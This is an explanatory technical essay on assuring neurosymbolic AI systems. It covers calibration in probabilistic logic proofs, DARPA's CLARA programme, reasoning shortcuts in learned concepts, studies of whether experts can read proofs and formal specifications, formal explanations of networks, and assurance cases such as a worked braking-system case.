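Every inference step was valid, so a proof checker would find no error. The error lies in the network's calibration, the match between its probabilities and real frequencies. Engineers can check calibration only with labelled images. If the network is well calibrated, about 900 of every 1,000 images that it classifies as 3 with probability 0.9 should be threes. The result may not hold for other handwriting or a different scanner.

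If engineers know only that the true frequency p lies between 0.7 and 0.9, they can use that range in the proof. The probability of 7 is 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p), or 0.2 + 0.6p, which lies between 0.62 and 0.74. This conclusion is weaker, but it is correct as long as p is within the assumed range.

Calibration does not guarantee independence either. If both digits are on the same smudged page, the network may tend to misread them together. The probability of 7 could then be anywhere from 0.70 (if the less likely digits never occur together) to 0.90 (if they occur together as often as possible), even if the readings of each image are perfectly calibrated.

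### DARPA's CLARA programme

CLARA aims to make it routine to combine learned and rule-based components in this way. DARPA argues that tacking reasoning tools onto a language model, as most of the industry does, is a limited way to provide assurance. In its answers to applicants, DARPA (2026) says that such tools typically receive requests from a model. In the systems CLARA is meant to produce, reasoning would instead be part of how the model learns and reaches its outputs.

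This argument has some force, because a separate tool can reject a bad answer but cannot change what the network has learned, and it can check only what the network sends it. However, evidence for the alternative is still limited. Grosof uses DeepProbLog to show that the combination is possible, with digit addition as the example. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*, DARPA's researchers see preliminary hope in existing systems of this kind, but also significant limitations.

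The programme has two technical areas. Teams in the first develop the theory and software for combining particular kinds of learning and reasoning. Teams in the second build a library that lets other people connect these tools. Language models are eligible as a type of neural network, and the permitted kinds of reasoning include logic programs, classical logic and answer set programs. DARPA pays each team at most $2 million over two years.

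These are the main targets for teams in the first area:

| Measure | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Full, through automatic proofs | Full, through automatic proofs |
| Error rate | No higher than the best existing system's | No higher than the best existing system's |
| Kinds of AI closely combined | At least two, including one learned and one reasoning | At least three, including two learned and one reasoning |
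| Running time | Polynomial when producing outputs | Polynomial when producing outputs and in training |
| Reliability on the whole task | Better than existing systems | Better than existing systems |
| Training data needed | No target | Less than existing systems need |

Verifiability also includes a requirement about how readable the proofs are, which the next section examines.

The target for running time is demanding because calculating exact probabilities can take exponential time. In Grosof's example, fully describing how 600 true-or-false statements depend on one another could require 2⁶⁰⁰ numbers. If the statements fall into 60 independent groups of ten, about 61,000 numbers are enough.

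One applicant objected that developers often do not know the groups in advance and that the groups can change with the data. DARPA replied that learning this structure is one of the programme's technical challenges and need not make the calculation intractable. But if a team gets the groups wrong, its conclusions can be wrong for the same reason as with the smudged digits. A polynomial running time can also be too slow in practice. If it grows with the tenth power of the input's size, doubling the input multiplies it by 1,024.

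The interval bounds DARPA mentioned in its reply about calibration could be as simple as a range from 0.62 to 0.74. The applicant who raised calibration also asked how probable it must be that terrorists are using a school before a system may accept a target area that contains a school bus. DARPA's reply gave no threshold, and no proof can supply one, because the threshold depends on how people weigh the possible harms.

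Another applicant asked who would be responsible for grounding, the link between a symbol such as "pedestrian" and what it stands for in the world. DARPA answered that teams in the first technical area could address it. None of the targets measures grounding directly. A system could meet the verifiability target even if some of its symbols stood for the wrong things, and testing against the reliability target would reveal this only if the test cases included situations where the error led to wrong decisions.

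DARPA planned to make its awards by 16 June 2026 and start the programme on 22 June. On that schedule, the 15-month first phase will end in September 2027, so the targets are better evidence of DARPA's ambitions than of what the approach can do.

### The earlier ANSR programme

DARPA had already funded related work for several years. *Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR)* (DARPA, 2022) invited proposals for combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning, and DARPA (2023) announced the selected teams. The programme's manager, Alvaro Velasquez, informally described trust as confidence that an autonomous system can perform an "underspecified task". This is a harder goal than verification, because a proof needs a specification that such a task lacks.

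ANSR focuses on autonomous systems, while CLARA is meant to provide general methods and a reusable library. According to West Point, one ANSR project, TrinityNS, received $6.4 million over four years. For this project, West Point researchers are working with three other institutions to develop a common operating picture, which is a shared view of a situation for the people who have to act on it.

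### Checking a language model from outside

In August 2025, Amazon made Automated Reasoning checks, the kind of tool that DARPA considers insufficient, generally available to its cloud customers. A company uploads a document, such as its parental leave policy, and a language model turns it into variables and logical rules that people can review. When a chatbot answers a question, language models translate the question and answer into statements about those variables. A solver then determines whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or is merely consistent with them. Amazon advertises an accuracy of up to 99%, but even at that rate, a service that checks 10,000 answers a day would get about 100 of them wrong.

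The solver is the most dependable part. Suppose an employee needs at least 12 months of service to take leave and writes, "I joined last spring." If the language model translates this as 12 months of service when the employee has worked only 10, the solver will approve the answer "yes" with a valid proof. Amazon's service has several language models translate the same text and reports an ambiguity if they disagree, but this does not catch a mistake that they all make.

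Errors can also enter when the service turns the document into rules. The policy might state that employees with at least 12 months of service can take leave. A literal translation is:

if months ≥ 12, then eligible

Suppose the chatbot tells an employee with six months of service that they are eligible. The answer is wrong, but the solver will find it consistent with this rule, which does not cover employees with less than 12 months of service. In a logic program, the same rule would make the employee ineligible, because nothing else makes them eligible. To get that result from the solver, the rule has to be written with "if and only if". Two tools can therefore produce different results from the same words, which is a good argument for a shared semantics.

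Closer integration would not remove the problem of translation, because a network inside a logic program also has to connect words or pixels to symbols. An outside check has the advantage of translating into statements that people can read and correct. When a network learns its own symbols during training, people see only the names that the programmers gave those symbols.

### Reasoning shortcuts

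Rules alone often do not determine what a network's symbols stand for. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) studies networks that learn the symbols in a set of rules from examples labelled only with the final answer. It defines a reasoning shortcut as a solution that fits the training data as well as any other but whose symbols do not match the real concepts.

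Consider a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. During training, the network sees pictures labelled "stop" or "go", but nobody labels the pedestrians and lights. It could learn to use each symbol for the other concept. The car would still make every decision correctly, and training would have no reason to correct it. The trouble starts when engineers put the same network into an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency:

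| What is in the picture | What the network reports | Ordinary car | Ambulance in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only a pedestrian | Red light | Stops, correctly | Drives at the pedestrian |
| Only a red light | Pedestrian | Stops, correctly | Stops unnecessarily |
| Both | Both | Stops, correctly | Stops, correctly |
| Neither | Neither | Goes, correctly | Goes, correctly |

The ordinary car's explanations are already false in the first two rows. When the car stops for a pedestrian, the proof gives a red light as the reason. The proof is valid, since "stop" does follow from "red_light", but its premise is false. Similarly, engineers might prove that the car always stops when "pedestrian" is true, but the result would be about red lights.

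Marconato and colleagues also derived a formula for the number of shortcuts. This example has four combinations of pedestrian and red light. The network must report "neither" correctly, or the car would stop at a clear junction. The other three combinations all lead to "stop", so the network can report each of them as any of the three. This gives 3³ = 27 ways to fit the training data perfectly, and 26 of them are shortcuts. The calculation assumes that the network can learn any of these patterns. More pictures of the same kind would not help, because the data already include every combination.

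In experiments, Marconato and colleagues found shortcuts even with large, unbiased data sets. The problem also affects methods other than DeepProbLog, because it arises mainly from the rules. In the 2025 overview, Marconato and colleagues report shortcuts in many standard tests but say it is difficult to estimate how common shortcuts are in real applications. They also point out that shortcuts do no harm if people need only correct answers that obey the rules. Assurance usually requires more, because engineers want to reuse components and rely on the explanations.

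Some tasks have no shortcuts. If one network reads each digit separately and the training data include pairs of identical digits, the correct sums determine how it must read every digit. Two images of a 3 must add up to 6, so the network has to read each as 3. But if the task is only to report whether two binary digits differ, the network could read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still give the right answer every time.

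Engineers can look for shortcuts before training. A tool called countrss estimates how many shortcuts a task allows. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) presents a search that determines whether the rules allow any shortcuts, and a method that adds constraints until none remain. A domain expert would still have to confirm that the added constraints are true.

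### Remedies for shortcuts

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. If people mark the pedestrians and red lights in the training pictures, a network that swaps them no longer fits the data. However, labels are expensive, and ruling out every shortcut can require examples of every combination of concepts. Twenty concepts, each present or absent, give more than a million combinations.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, reduced the labelling required to a handful of examples for each concept. Their network classifies a new picture partly by its similarity to these examples. It learned significantly better concepts in artificial tasks and in BDD-OIA, a driving task that uses real dashcam images. The method works best when the network represents pictures of the same concept similarly, which is more likely for handwritten digits than for partly hidden pedestrians.

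Engineers can also train one network on several tasks that use the same concepts. The overview by Marconato and colleagues illustrates this with two training examples, the digit pairs 4, 5 and 3, 2. If the network learns only from their sums, 9 and 5, it can read the four digits as 3, 6, 1 and 4. Adding their products, 20 and 6, rules out this shortcut. But swapping 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 changes neither the sums nor the products, so Marconato and colleagues are mistaken when they state that only the correct reading remains. A third task, deciding whether the first digit is larger than the second, would rule out the swap. Shortcuts are easy to overlook even in a tiny example, so engineers should check the combination of tasks with a program.

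Another option is to leave the shortcuts in place but make the network uncertain about the affected concepts. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, in a way that favours different solutions. All of them may recognise green lights, while only some confuse pedestrians with red lights. Averaging their predictions gives high confidence for green lights and low confidence for the other two, so people know which explanations to distrust and can focus their labelling on those concepts. A newer method, NeSyDM, gets similar or better results with a single network.

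A logic program can calculate the wrong probability from these averages. Suppose one network reports only a pedestrian and another reports only a red light. Each report alone leads to "stop" with certainty. The average gives each concept a probability of 0.5, and if the program treats the concepts as independent, it calculates the probability of "stop" as 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Running the program on each network's report and then averaging the conclusions gives the correct answer, 1.

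None of these remedies is reliable enough for a complex task. According to the 2025 overview, labelling the concepts prevented every shortcut in tests with digits and simple artificial images, but not in the driving task. Researchers have tried three other remedies on the driving task, including a few labelled examples, and none removed every shortcut.

Engineers therefore need to test the symbols as well as the decisions. This requires pictures that contain only a pedestrian or only a red light, labelled with which one is there. Pictures with both are of little use, because a network that swaps the two symbols still gives the right report. Engineers can then apply the rule of three to each kind of picture separately.

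## Whether experts can understand and correct the proofs

Even when a system's symbols mean what they should and its proofs are valid, the proofs may be of little use to the people who have to rely on them. A domain expert might want a proof to show the steps that led to a decision, explain the reasons for the rules, or help find and fix a mistake. Every proof contains the steps, but many don't explain the rules or make mistakes easy to fix.

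### Steps, reasons and repairs

Suppose the car from the braking example is travelling at 20 metres per second and orders full braking. In plain words, the proof is:

- The controller orders full braking.
  - Rule: it does so whenever the estimated distance is below the danger threshold.
  - The estimated distance is 29 metres.
    - Rule: the estimate is the median of the three sensor readings.
    - The radar reads 29 metres, the laser 28.8 metres and the camera 41 metres.
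  - The danger threshold is 31.5 metres.
    - Rule: at speed v, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 + 0.2v + v²/16.
    - The speed is 20 metres per second.

A brake engineer can check every line of this, but nothing in it explains the number 16. It is twice 8, because the rule is based on full braking slowing the car by 8 metres per second every second, as on a dry road. If a wet road halves that rate, the engineer should replace 16 with 8, which raises the threshold to 56.5 metres. Someone who suspects the car brakes too late but does not know where the 16 comes from cannot tell which number to change.

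MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to recommend antibiotics, had the same weakness. When doctors asked why it had reached a conclusion, it printed the rules it had used. William Clancey tried to teach medical students with these rules and explained in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983) that they were not enough because they left out the reasons behind them. One rule advised against giving tetracycline to children under eight but did not mention that the drug can permanently stain growing teeth. A doctor who knows the reason can break the rule when a child's life is at risk and no other drug will work.

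Another rule applied to patients who were over 17 and alcoholic. The age condition was there only to stop MYCIN from asking whether a young child was an alcoholic. It had no medical purpose, but nobody could tell this from the printed rule. Clancey analysed the rules but did not measure how well doctors understood them.

Developers can write down the reason for each rule, but a proof checker cannot verify that the reason is true. Reasons matter less in some fields, such as compliance, where an officer often needs to know only which paragraph of a regulation a rule comes from. Compliance is therefore a good field in which to try logical explanations.

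### The bank-regulation pilot

A proof shows how the answer follows from the rules, whereas a language model's explanation of its reasoning may not match the computation that produced the answer. Experts can also change one rule and rerun the program, while correcting a neural network usually means retraining it, with side effects that are hard to predict.

Grosof illustrates these advantages with a pilot on Regulation W, a US Federal Reserve rule that limits transactions between a bank and its affiliates. Affiliates are companies linked to the bank by ownership, control or advice. According to Coherent Knowledge's *Demo*, the pilot ran from June 2013 to June 2014 and included Wells Fargo and the research institute SRI International. Grosof was the pilot's technical lead and also ran Coherent Knowledge, which supplied the software.

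*Automated Decision Support for Financial Regulatory/Policy Compliance, using Textual Rulelog* (Grosof, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2015) describes how the team's system worked. The developers rewrote the regulation in clearer English sentences and turned each sentence into a logical rule. They also gave the program templates for turning logic back into English. A user could ask which proposed transactions the regulation prohibited, and the program might list a $23 million loan from "Pacific Bank" to a company called "Maui Sunset". If the user clicked "Why", the program displayed the proof as an outline, and the user could open any line to see the reasons for it.

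One rule in the pilot exempts certain purchases from an affiliate if the asset has a ready market, meaning it is easy to sell. Another states that shares in any company listed on the New York Stock Exchange have a ready market. A compliance officer might object that this is false when the exchange has suspended trading in the shares. The officer could see from the proof which rule to correct, and the developers could add an exception for suspended shares.

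Grosof's presentation to CLARA applicants describes the pilot as about 1,000 times faster than the "essentially manual" practice of 2015 and a million times cheaper for each additional decision, with a false-alarm rate about 100 times lower. It cites the 2015 paper, which contains none of these figures. The paper also reports no measured comparison with existing practice and no test of whether compliance staff understood the explanations.

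The gains in speed and cost are plausible, since a computer can apply rules far faster than a person. The false-alarm figure is harder to accept, because measuring it would have required transactions with known correct answers, and the paper does not describe any. The pilot covered only part of the regulation, and Coherent Knowledge describes the pilot's data as a simulated example. The paper itself forecast that the approach would make compliance at least several per cent more productive.

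Grosof and colleagues report that the explanations helped the developers find missing and incorrect rules. This is useful evidence, but several developers were experts in logic, so it does not show that a compliance officer could have found the same mistakes.

### CLARA's target for readable proofs

CLARA requires explanations to be hierarchical and in the style of natural deduction, a form of proof in which each line follows from others by a simple step, as in school geometry. When a reader opens a line, it may unfold into at most ten parts. The braking proof above is well within this limit, since no line unfolds into more than three.

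The limit applies to each step, not to the whole proof. If every line unfolds into ten others, the fourth level has 10,000 lines, and checking them all at ten seconds each would take about 28 hours. An expert may not have to check them all, because the lines are arranged in a hierarchy. If the conclusion is wrong, the expert can look for a false line among the ten below it, open that line and repeat, reaching the fourth level after reading at most 40 lines. This works only if the expert can recognise a false line at every level.

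Research teams can show they meet the target by counting the parts of each step. None of CLARA's six published measures records whether an expert understood a proof or corrected a mistake. DARPA also does not expect the teams to need ethics review for studies on people, although its independent evaluators could run such studies. A team could therefore meet every published target without finding out whether a compliance officer can use its proofs, or whether ten parts per step is a better limit than five or twenty.

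### How well people read formal specifications

Researchers have often assumed that people can understand a system once its rules are written in logic. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) examined 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, which can express when something holds, such as "always" or "eventually". None of the papers had tested the claim on anyone other than their own authors.

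Siu and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 62 adults, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag played on a grid. In each case, a specification in temporal logic restricted how the blue team's robots could move. Participants had to decide whether every permitted plan would win, whether some permitted plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet the specification. They saw the specifications as formulas, as indented English text or as decision trees.

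On average, participants judged 45% of the cases correctly. Half of the 60 specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", and they were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed the robots to lose. This is the most dangerous kind of mistake in a safety review, because the reviewer approves a system that can fail.

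Participants preferred the English text, but the data did not show that it made them more accurate. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but were about as confident when wrong as when right. The participants were new to the task, so engineers who know their own system well might do better. But the specifications were short, with at most 49 symbols, and real ones are often much longer.

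Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, studied which mistakes people make. The project began after two of the researchers heard a speaker make a mistake while introducing temporal logic, and nobody in the audience pointed it out. The team tested students on a university logic course and researchers who had used temporal logic before. These are the shares of wrong answers in three of the surveys:

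| Participants | Explaining a formula in English | Writing a formula from English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". Without it, the rule "if there is a pedestrian, brake" would apply only at the first moment of a car's journey. Many participants also misread "until". In this logic, "the car brakes until it has stopped" guarantees that the car will stop, but they thought it allowed the car to brake forever without stopping.

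These results suggest that experts will find it easier to check a formula than to write one. An expert who wants to correct a rule could therefore describe the change in English, let a language model write the formula, and check the result on examples. Examples help because the expert can judge one case at a time instead of every possible case at once. Siu and colleagues reanalysed data from Greenman and colleagues and found that people were better at judging whether one sequence of events satisfied a formula than participants in the capture-the-flag experiment had been at judging every permitted plan. However, the two groups had different training and chose from different numbers of possible answers.

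### How well people follow proofs

A proof about a single decision should be easier to understand than a specification, because the reader does not have to imagine every possible case, but following it still requires some logical skill. *JustLogic* (2025), a test of deductive reasoning for language models, was also given to 18 people, who answered seven questions each and scored 73% on average. Accuracy did not clearly fall as the proofs grew from size 1 to size 7, but the sample was too small to rule out a decline. Participants had to work out the answers themselves, so the test did not measure how well they could follow a finished proof.

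Several participants in *EUCA* (2021), a study of explanations for people without technical training, did not understand a decision tree with just two features and two layers. Many looked only at the branch that applied to their own case. A proof has the advantage of leaving out the branches that did not affect the decision.

Experts in logic disagree about what makes a proof readable. *On the Eve of True Explainability for OWL Ontologies* (2022) reports interviews with ten people who often work with description logics, which define the terms of fields such as medicine. They disagreed about whether a long proof with simple steps is easier to understand than a short one with intricate steps. CLARA's limit of ten parts does not settle what makes a proof readable, since a step with two parts can be harder to follow than one with ten.

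*Evonne* (2022) describes a proof viewer that lets readers hide or reveal parts of a proof and shows possible ways to remove an unwanted conclusion. Showing these repairs is important because a conclusion can have several proofs. For example, if a self-driving car wrongly detects both a pedestrian and a red light, and either is enough to make it stop, correcting only one error will not change its decision.

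The most encouraging experiment tested explanations that language models helped write. In *Explorable Proofs*, Kambhamettu, Crichton and colleagues (2026) used Claude to translate written mathematical proofs into Lean, and GPT-5.1 to link the two versions and write templates for worked examples. Readers could choose a number, see each step worked out for it, and trace which earlier steps a line depended on. If the number violated one of the theorem's assumptions, the display showed where the proof failed. Lean calculated the values in the examples, so the language model could not get the arithmetic wrong.

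Sixteen computer science students studied one pair of theorems with this tool and another with ordinary written proofs and the chatbot Gemini. They had 15 minutes for each pair and then answered questions from memory. They averaged 2.59 out of 3 with the tool and 1.67 with the written proofs and chatbot. An instructor who did not know which tool the students had used compared their descriptions of the proofs, and preferred those written after using the new tool in 78% of comparisons for one task and 90% for the other. The tool made no clear difference to how well students could put the steps of a proof back in order.

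A similar tool could let a brake engineer change the braking force from 8 to 4 and see which line of the proof fails. The experiment does not show that this would work for engineers, since nearly all the participants had taken a course in proofs and the theorems were simple. The proofs were also correct, so nobody had to find a mistake. In one proof, the software recovered only 19 of the 22 links between steps, and a missing link could mislead someone looking for the source of an error.

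Experts' opinions of an explanation are not a reliable measure of its value. Kambhamettu and colleagues mention an earlier set of annotated proofs that students liked but did not measurably improve their understanding. People in the capture-the-flag experiment also preferred the English text but did not do measurably better with it.

### Explaining a neural network's decision

In a system with learned parts, the proof may contain a line such as "the camera reports a pedestrian", which the logic program cannot unfold any further. Formal explanations can provide some detail about how the network reached that answer. The most common kind is a sufficient reason, also called an abductive explanation. It is a set of input features that fixes the answer whatever values the other features take. For a network f and an input x, a set S is sufficient if

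for every x′ with x′ᵢ = xᵢ for all i in S, f(x′) = f(x)

Every feature in the set should be necessary, so removing any one must allow the answer to change. A contrastive explanation instead gives a minimal set of features that could change the answer if they took other values.

The median rule provides a small example. The car is travelling at 20 metres per second, and the radar, laser and camera read 29, 28.8 and 41 metres. The radar and laser readings are together a sufficient reason to brake, because the median stays below 31.5 metres whatever the camera reads, but neither is sufficient alone. Each is also a contrastive explanation, because if either one alone rose to 60 metres, the median would be 41 metres and the car would not brake.

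A program can find a sufficient reason for a network's answer by starting with all the features fixed and trying to free them one at a time. Each time, a verifier checks whether the answer could change. If it could, the feature stays fixed. A camera image of 1,000 by 600 pixels would need 600,000 checks, which would take about a week at one second each. The resulting set has no unnecessary pixels, but a different set might be smaller, and finding the smallest is generally much harder.

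The explanation can also be too large to read. If a network computes whether an odd number of lights are on, changing any light changes the answer, so the explanation must include all of them. For an image, a sufficient reason may contain thousands of pixels, because if fewer were fixed, the rest could form a completely different picture. Researchers can get smaller explanations by allowing the other pixels to change only slightly, but these explanations cover only similar images.

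A decision can also have too many explanations. If 21 sensors decide by majority vote and all agree, any 11 of them are enough to determine the answer, so there are 352,716 sufficient reasons of the same minimal size. An expert who sees only one of these reasons might wrongly conclude that the other ten sensors did not matter.

Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods*, simplify the problem by considering one dangerous mistake. Suppose a network correctly recognises a stop sign, but engineers worry it could mistake the sign for a speed limit of 60. The method ranks the pixels by how strongly they affect the choice between the two answers. It then finds the longest list of top-ranked pixels for which a verifier can prove that small changes will not make the network choose "60" over "stop". It uses a binary search, so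 it needs only about 20 checks for 600,000 pixels.

These explanations are easy to misread. The highlights mark pixels that can change slightly without causing the mistake, but a reader might assume they are the reason the network recognised the sign. The guarantee also covers only the chosen pair of answers, so the network might still mistake the stop sign for "no passing".

Explanations are more readable when each feature means something to the expert. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) applies both kinds of explanation to sequences of events, including real event logs. Suppose a company requires approval before every payment, and its log shows a payment at step 4 but no approval at steps 1 to 3. A sufficient reason for the violation is the payment together with all three missing approvals. If the payment came at step 1,001,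 the sufficient reason would include 1,000 missing approvals. But a contrastive explanation would still contain only one event, such as an approval at step 7 that would have prevented the violation. Contrastive explanations are therefore likely to be more useful to an auditor when logs are long.

### A test with planted errors

To find out whether proofs help experts correct a system, researchers can plant errors in it and see who finds them. The participants should be people who would do this work in practice, such as brake engineers with no training in logic, and they should not have helped to write the rules. The errors should include these kinds:

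| Error | Example | What an expert needs in order to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rule | The threshold contains v²/32 instead of v²/16 | Knowledge of stopping distances |
| Wrong fact | The proof gives the speed as 12 metres per second, but it was 20 | An independent record of the speed |
| Wrong grounding | The network reports a red light when there is only a pedestrian | The camera image |

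Some cases should contain no error. Otherwise, an expert who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Researchers should tell the participants that some cases contain errors but not how many.

Every participant should receive the decision, the rules, the sensor records and the camera image. Half of them, chosen at random, should also receive the proof. If only this half could see the rules or the image, the experiment could not show whether the proof itself had helped. A third group could receive an explanation written by a language model, which many companies would use instead of a proof.

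Researchers should record whether each expert notices the error, finds its source and repairs it, as well as how long this takes and how confident the expert is. They should then test the repaired system on new cases, because a change that corrects one decision can make others wrong.

The test needs more people than most of the studies above. Suppose 45% of experts find an error without the proof and 65% find it with the proof. If each expert judges one case, researchers need about 95 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They need fewer if each person judges several cases, but their analysis must account for the correlation between one person's answers.

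In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose judging a decision-maker's understanding by the ability to reason, explain, predict, challenge and revise. For example, a brake engineer who understands a proof could predict what the car will do at a different speed, or name an assumption that, if false, would make the proof irrelevant. Barrett and colleagues have designed tests of these abilities but have not yet tried them on people.

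Researchers should report the results for each kind of error separately, because a proof could help with some and do harm with others. A proof shows an expert which rule the car used, which should make a wrong formula easier to find. But if the network has mistaken a pedestrian for a red light, every later step will still be valid, and an expert who finds the proof convincing might be less likely to look at the camera image. If the experiment confirms this, developers could display the image next to the line about the red light and repeat the test.

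## Writing the assurance case and judging it

The carmaker now has proofs, test results, makers' guarantees and expert opinions about its braking system, and a regulator has to decide whether they are enough. An assurance case arranges this evidence under a tree of claims. The top claim is about the whole car, the sub-claims are about the things it depends on, and each sub-claim rests on evidence or further sub-claims. Engineers usually draw the tree as a diagram, but a table can hold the same content.

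### The case for the braking system

Suppose the carmaker wants to claim that, in dry weather and at speeds up to 30 metres per second, the car stops at least 2 metres short of a stationary vehicle in at least 99.7% of emergencies. Suppose also that it has tested claims 2, 5 and 6 below on about 4,600 independent cases each and found no failures. Each result supports a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 with 99% confidence.

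| Claim | Evidence | What it assumes | What would overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Behind vehicles at least 1.8 metres wide, the distance estimate is at most 0.5 metres too high | Makers' guarantees for the radar and laser; proof about the median rule | Both devices are as accurate as their makers state | A survey that finds either device outside its guarantee |
| 2. Behind narrower vehicles, a larger error occurs in at most 0.1% of emergencies | Test | The test drives resemble real emergencies | A cluster of errors, for example behind motorcycles at dusk |
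| 3. The controller orders full braking whenever the estimate is below the threshold | Proof about the compiled code | The processor behaves like its model | A log with an estimate below the threshold and no order to brake |
| 4. The speed reading is correct | Maker's guarantee | The tyres are the right size | A comparison with satellite measurements |
| 5. The connecting code passes on every value correctly and on time in at least 99.9% of emergencies | Test | The replayed drives include unusual values | A distance in centimetres, or a late message |
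| 6. The brakes take hold within 0.2 seconds and slow the car as specified in at least 99.9% of emergencies | Test | The tested cars and roads are typical | Longer stops with worn tyres |
| 7. If claims 1 to 6 hold in an emergency, the car stops 2 metres short | Proof | The controller checks the distance continuously; nobody pulls into the gap | A situation that breaks either assumption |
| 8. The car has no other way to fail | Judgement | The engineers know the system and the roads | A crash with a cause that is not in the table |

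The failure rates in claims 2, 5 and 6 add up to at most 0.3%, with at least 97% confidence. This confidence level accounts for the chance that the test samples were misleading, but not for the chance that a maker's guarantee is false or that the engineers overlooked a danger.

Software such as the tool of Vin and colleagues can print such a case, but people still have to look for reasons why it might be wrong, and record each one with its answer. Three examples for the braking system are:

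- **The controller does not check the distance continuously.** At ten checks a second, the car can cover 3 metres between checks, more than the 2 metres to spare. The engineers can answer this doubt by adding 0.1v to the threshold and repeating the proofs of claims 3 and 7.
- **Dirt could affect several sensors at once.** The makers' guarantees may not apply to dirty sensors. This doubt stays open until the engineers have asked the makers and tested dirty sensors together.
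- **Another driver could pull into the gap.** The engineers cannot prevent this, so they estimate how often it happens, and the carmaker and regulator decide whether to accept the risk.

### Assurance 2.0

In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose stricter rules for writing and challenging these cases. In many existing cases, the sub-claims make the claim above them likely but do not guarantee it. Bloomfield and Rushby want every step to be deductive, so that a false conclusion always means a false sub-claim. An argument that goes through a list of dangers then also needs a claim, such as claim 8, that the list is complete. If engineers cannot support this claim yet, they can add a "something missing here" entry to keep track of the gap.

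Evidence also has to distinguish a claim from its opposite. Let P(e | c) be the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and P(e | ¬c) the probability if it is false. One measure of the weight of the evidence, from John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim, is

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c))

Suppose the camera network fails on either one drive in 10,000 or one in 1,000. The probability of 3,000 drives without a failure is 74% in the first case and 5% in the second, so this run has a weight of 0.87 for the lower rate. With only 300 drives, the probabilities are 97% and 74%, and the weight is 0.13. A good record from an earlier version of the network has no weight if it would be equally likely whether or not the new version is accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby usually prefer rough judgements such as "high" or "low" to exact figures, because the main benefit of weighing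 evidence is that people have to consider the opposite claim.

A defeater is a reason to doubt the assurance case. Some defeaters show that the evidence is too weak, for example because the test drives included no motorcycles. Others are evidence that the claim is false, such as a log of a late braking order. Engineers must search for defeaters and either refute them or change the system or the case. The case is good enough when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Smaller doubts may remain if people have examined and accepted them.

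### Putting a number on confidence

A decision-maker might want to know how likely the top claim is to be true. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate this for part of a case arguing that an AI model could not give attackers dangerous help with hacking. The argument needed all seven of that part's components to hold, so reaching 95% confidence in the conclusion required about 99.3% confidence in each. Multiplying the seven probabilities gives almost the same answer as adding up the seven chances of error and subtracting the total from 100%.

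A complete case has many more components. If we have 99.3% confidence in each of 100 components, multiplying these confidences gives about 50% for the whole case, while adding up the doubts guarantees only 30%. Barrett and colleagues expect even 99.3% to be very hard to justify for judgements about the future. Separate arguments for the same claim could lower the confidence required, as long as they do not share a weakness.

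The figures for individual components are often personal estimates. Barrett and colleagues suggest making them easier to reproduce by having several language models act as an expert panel. However, the models may all make the same mistake. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models that found substantially correlated errors, so agreement between them is weak evidence until someone has checked it against known answers.

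Another approach is to count defeaters, which are doubts about the case. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 18|20 means engineers have resolved 18 of the 20 doubts they found. The count does not show how much each doubt matters. It can also make a careless search look better than a thorough one, since 2|2 looks better than 18|20. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that in many situations, engineers simply judge that no significant doubts remain and call their confidence "adequate".

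*Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) argues that no single measure can capture confidence. It uses answer set programming to analyse the logic of Assurance 2.0 cases. Such a program can find gaps in an argument, but people have to judge whether the premises are true. Numbers are most useful for showing which premise needs more work. In the braking case, another thousand test stops would add little if nobody has checked the radar maker's guarantee.

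### When a convincing case is wrong

In 2006, a British Nimrod surveillance plane caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The plane had a recent safety case. An official inquiry led by Charles Haddon-Cave found the case was full of errors and missed the main dangers, partly because the people involved assumed the plane was safe anyway.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a decision. They see a risk of this in work on the most advanced AI models, where safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because it showed no dangerous behaviour in tests. They point out that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers reduced its risks throughout its development, and testing was only one step. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt instead argues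 that writing safety cases is bad for people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks from the start of development.

A machine-checked proof could make paper safety harder to spot. Claims 3 and 7 in the braking case look much more rigorous than claim 8, and they may lead a reader to trust the whole case. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend having someone write a counter-case, which argues that the top claim is false. A counter-case for the braking system might start with the worn tyres of a five-year-old car.

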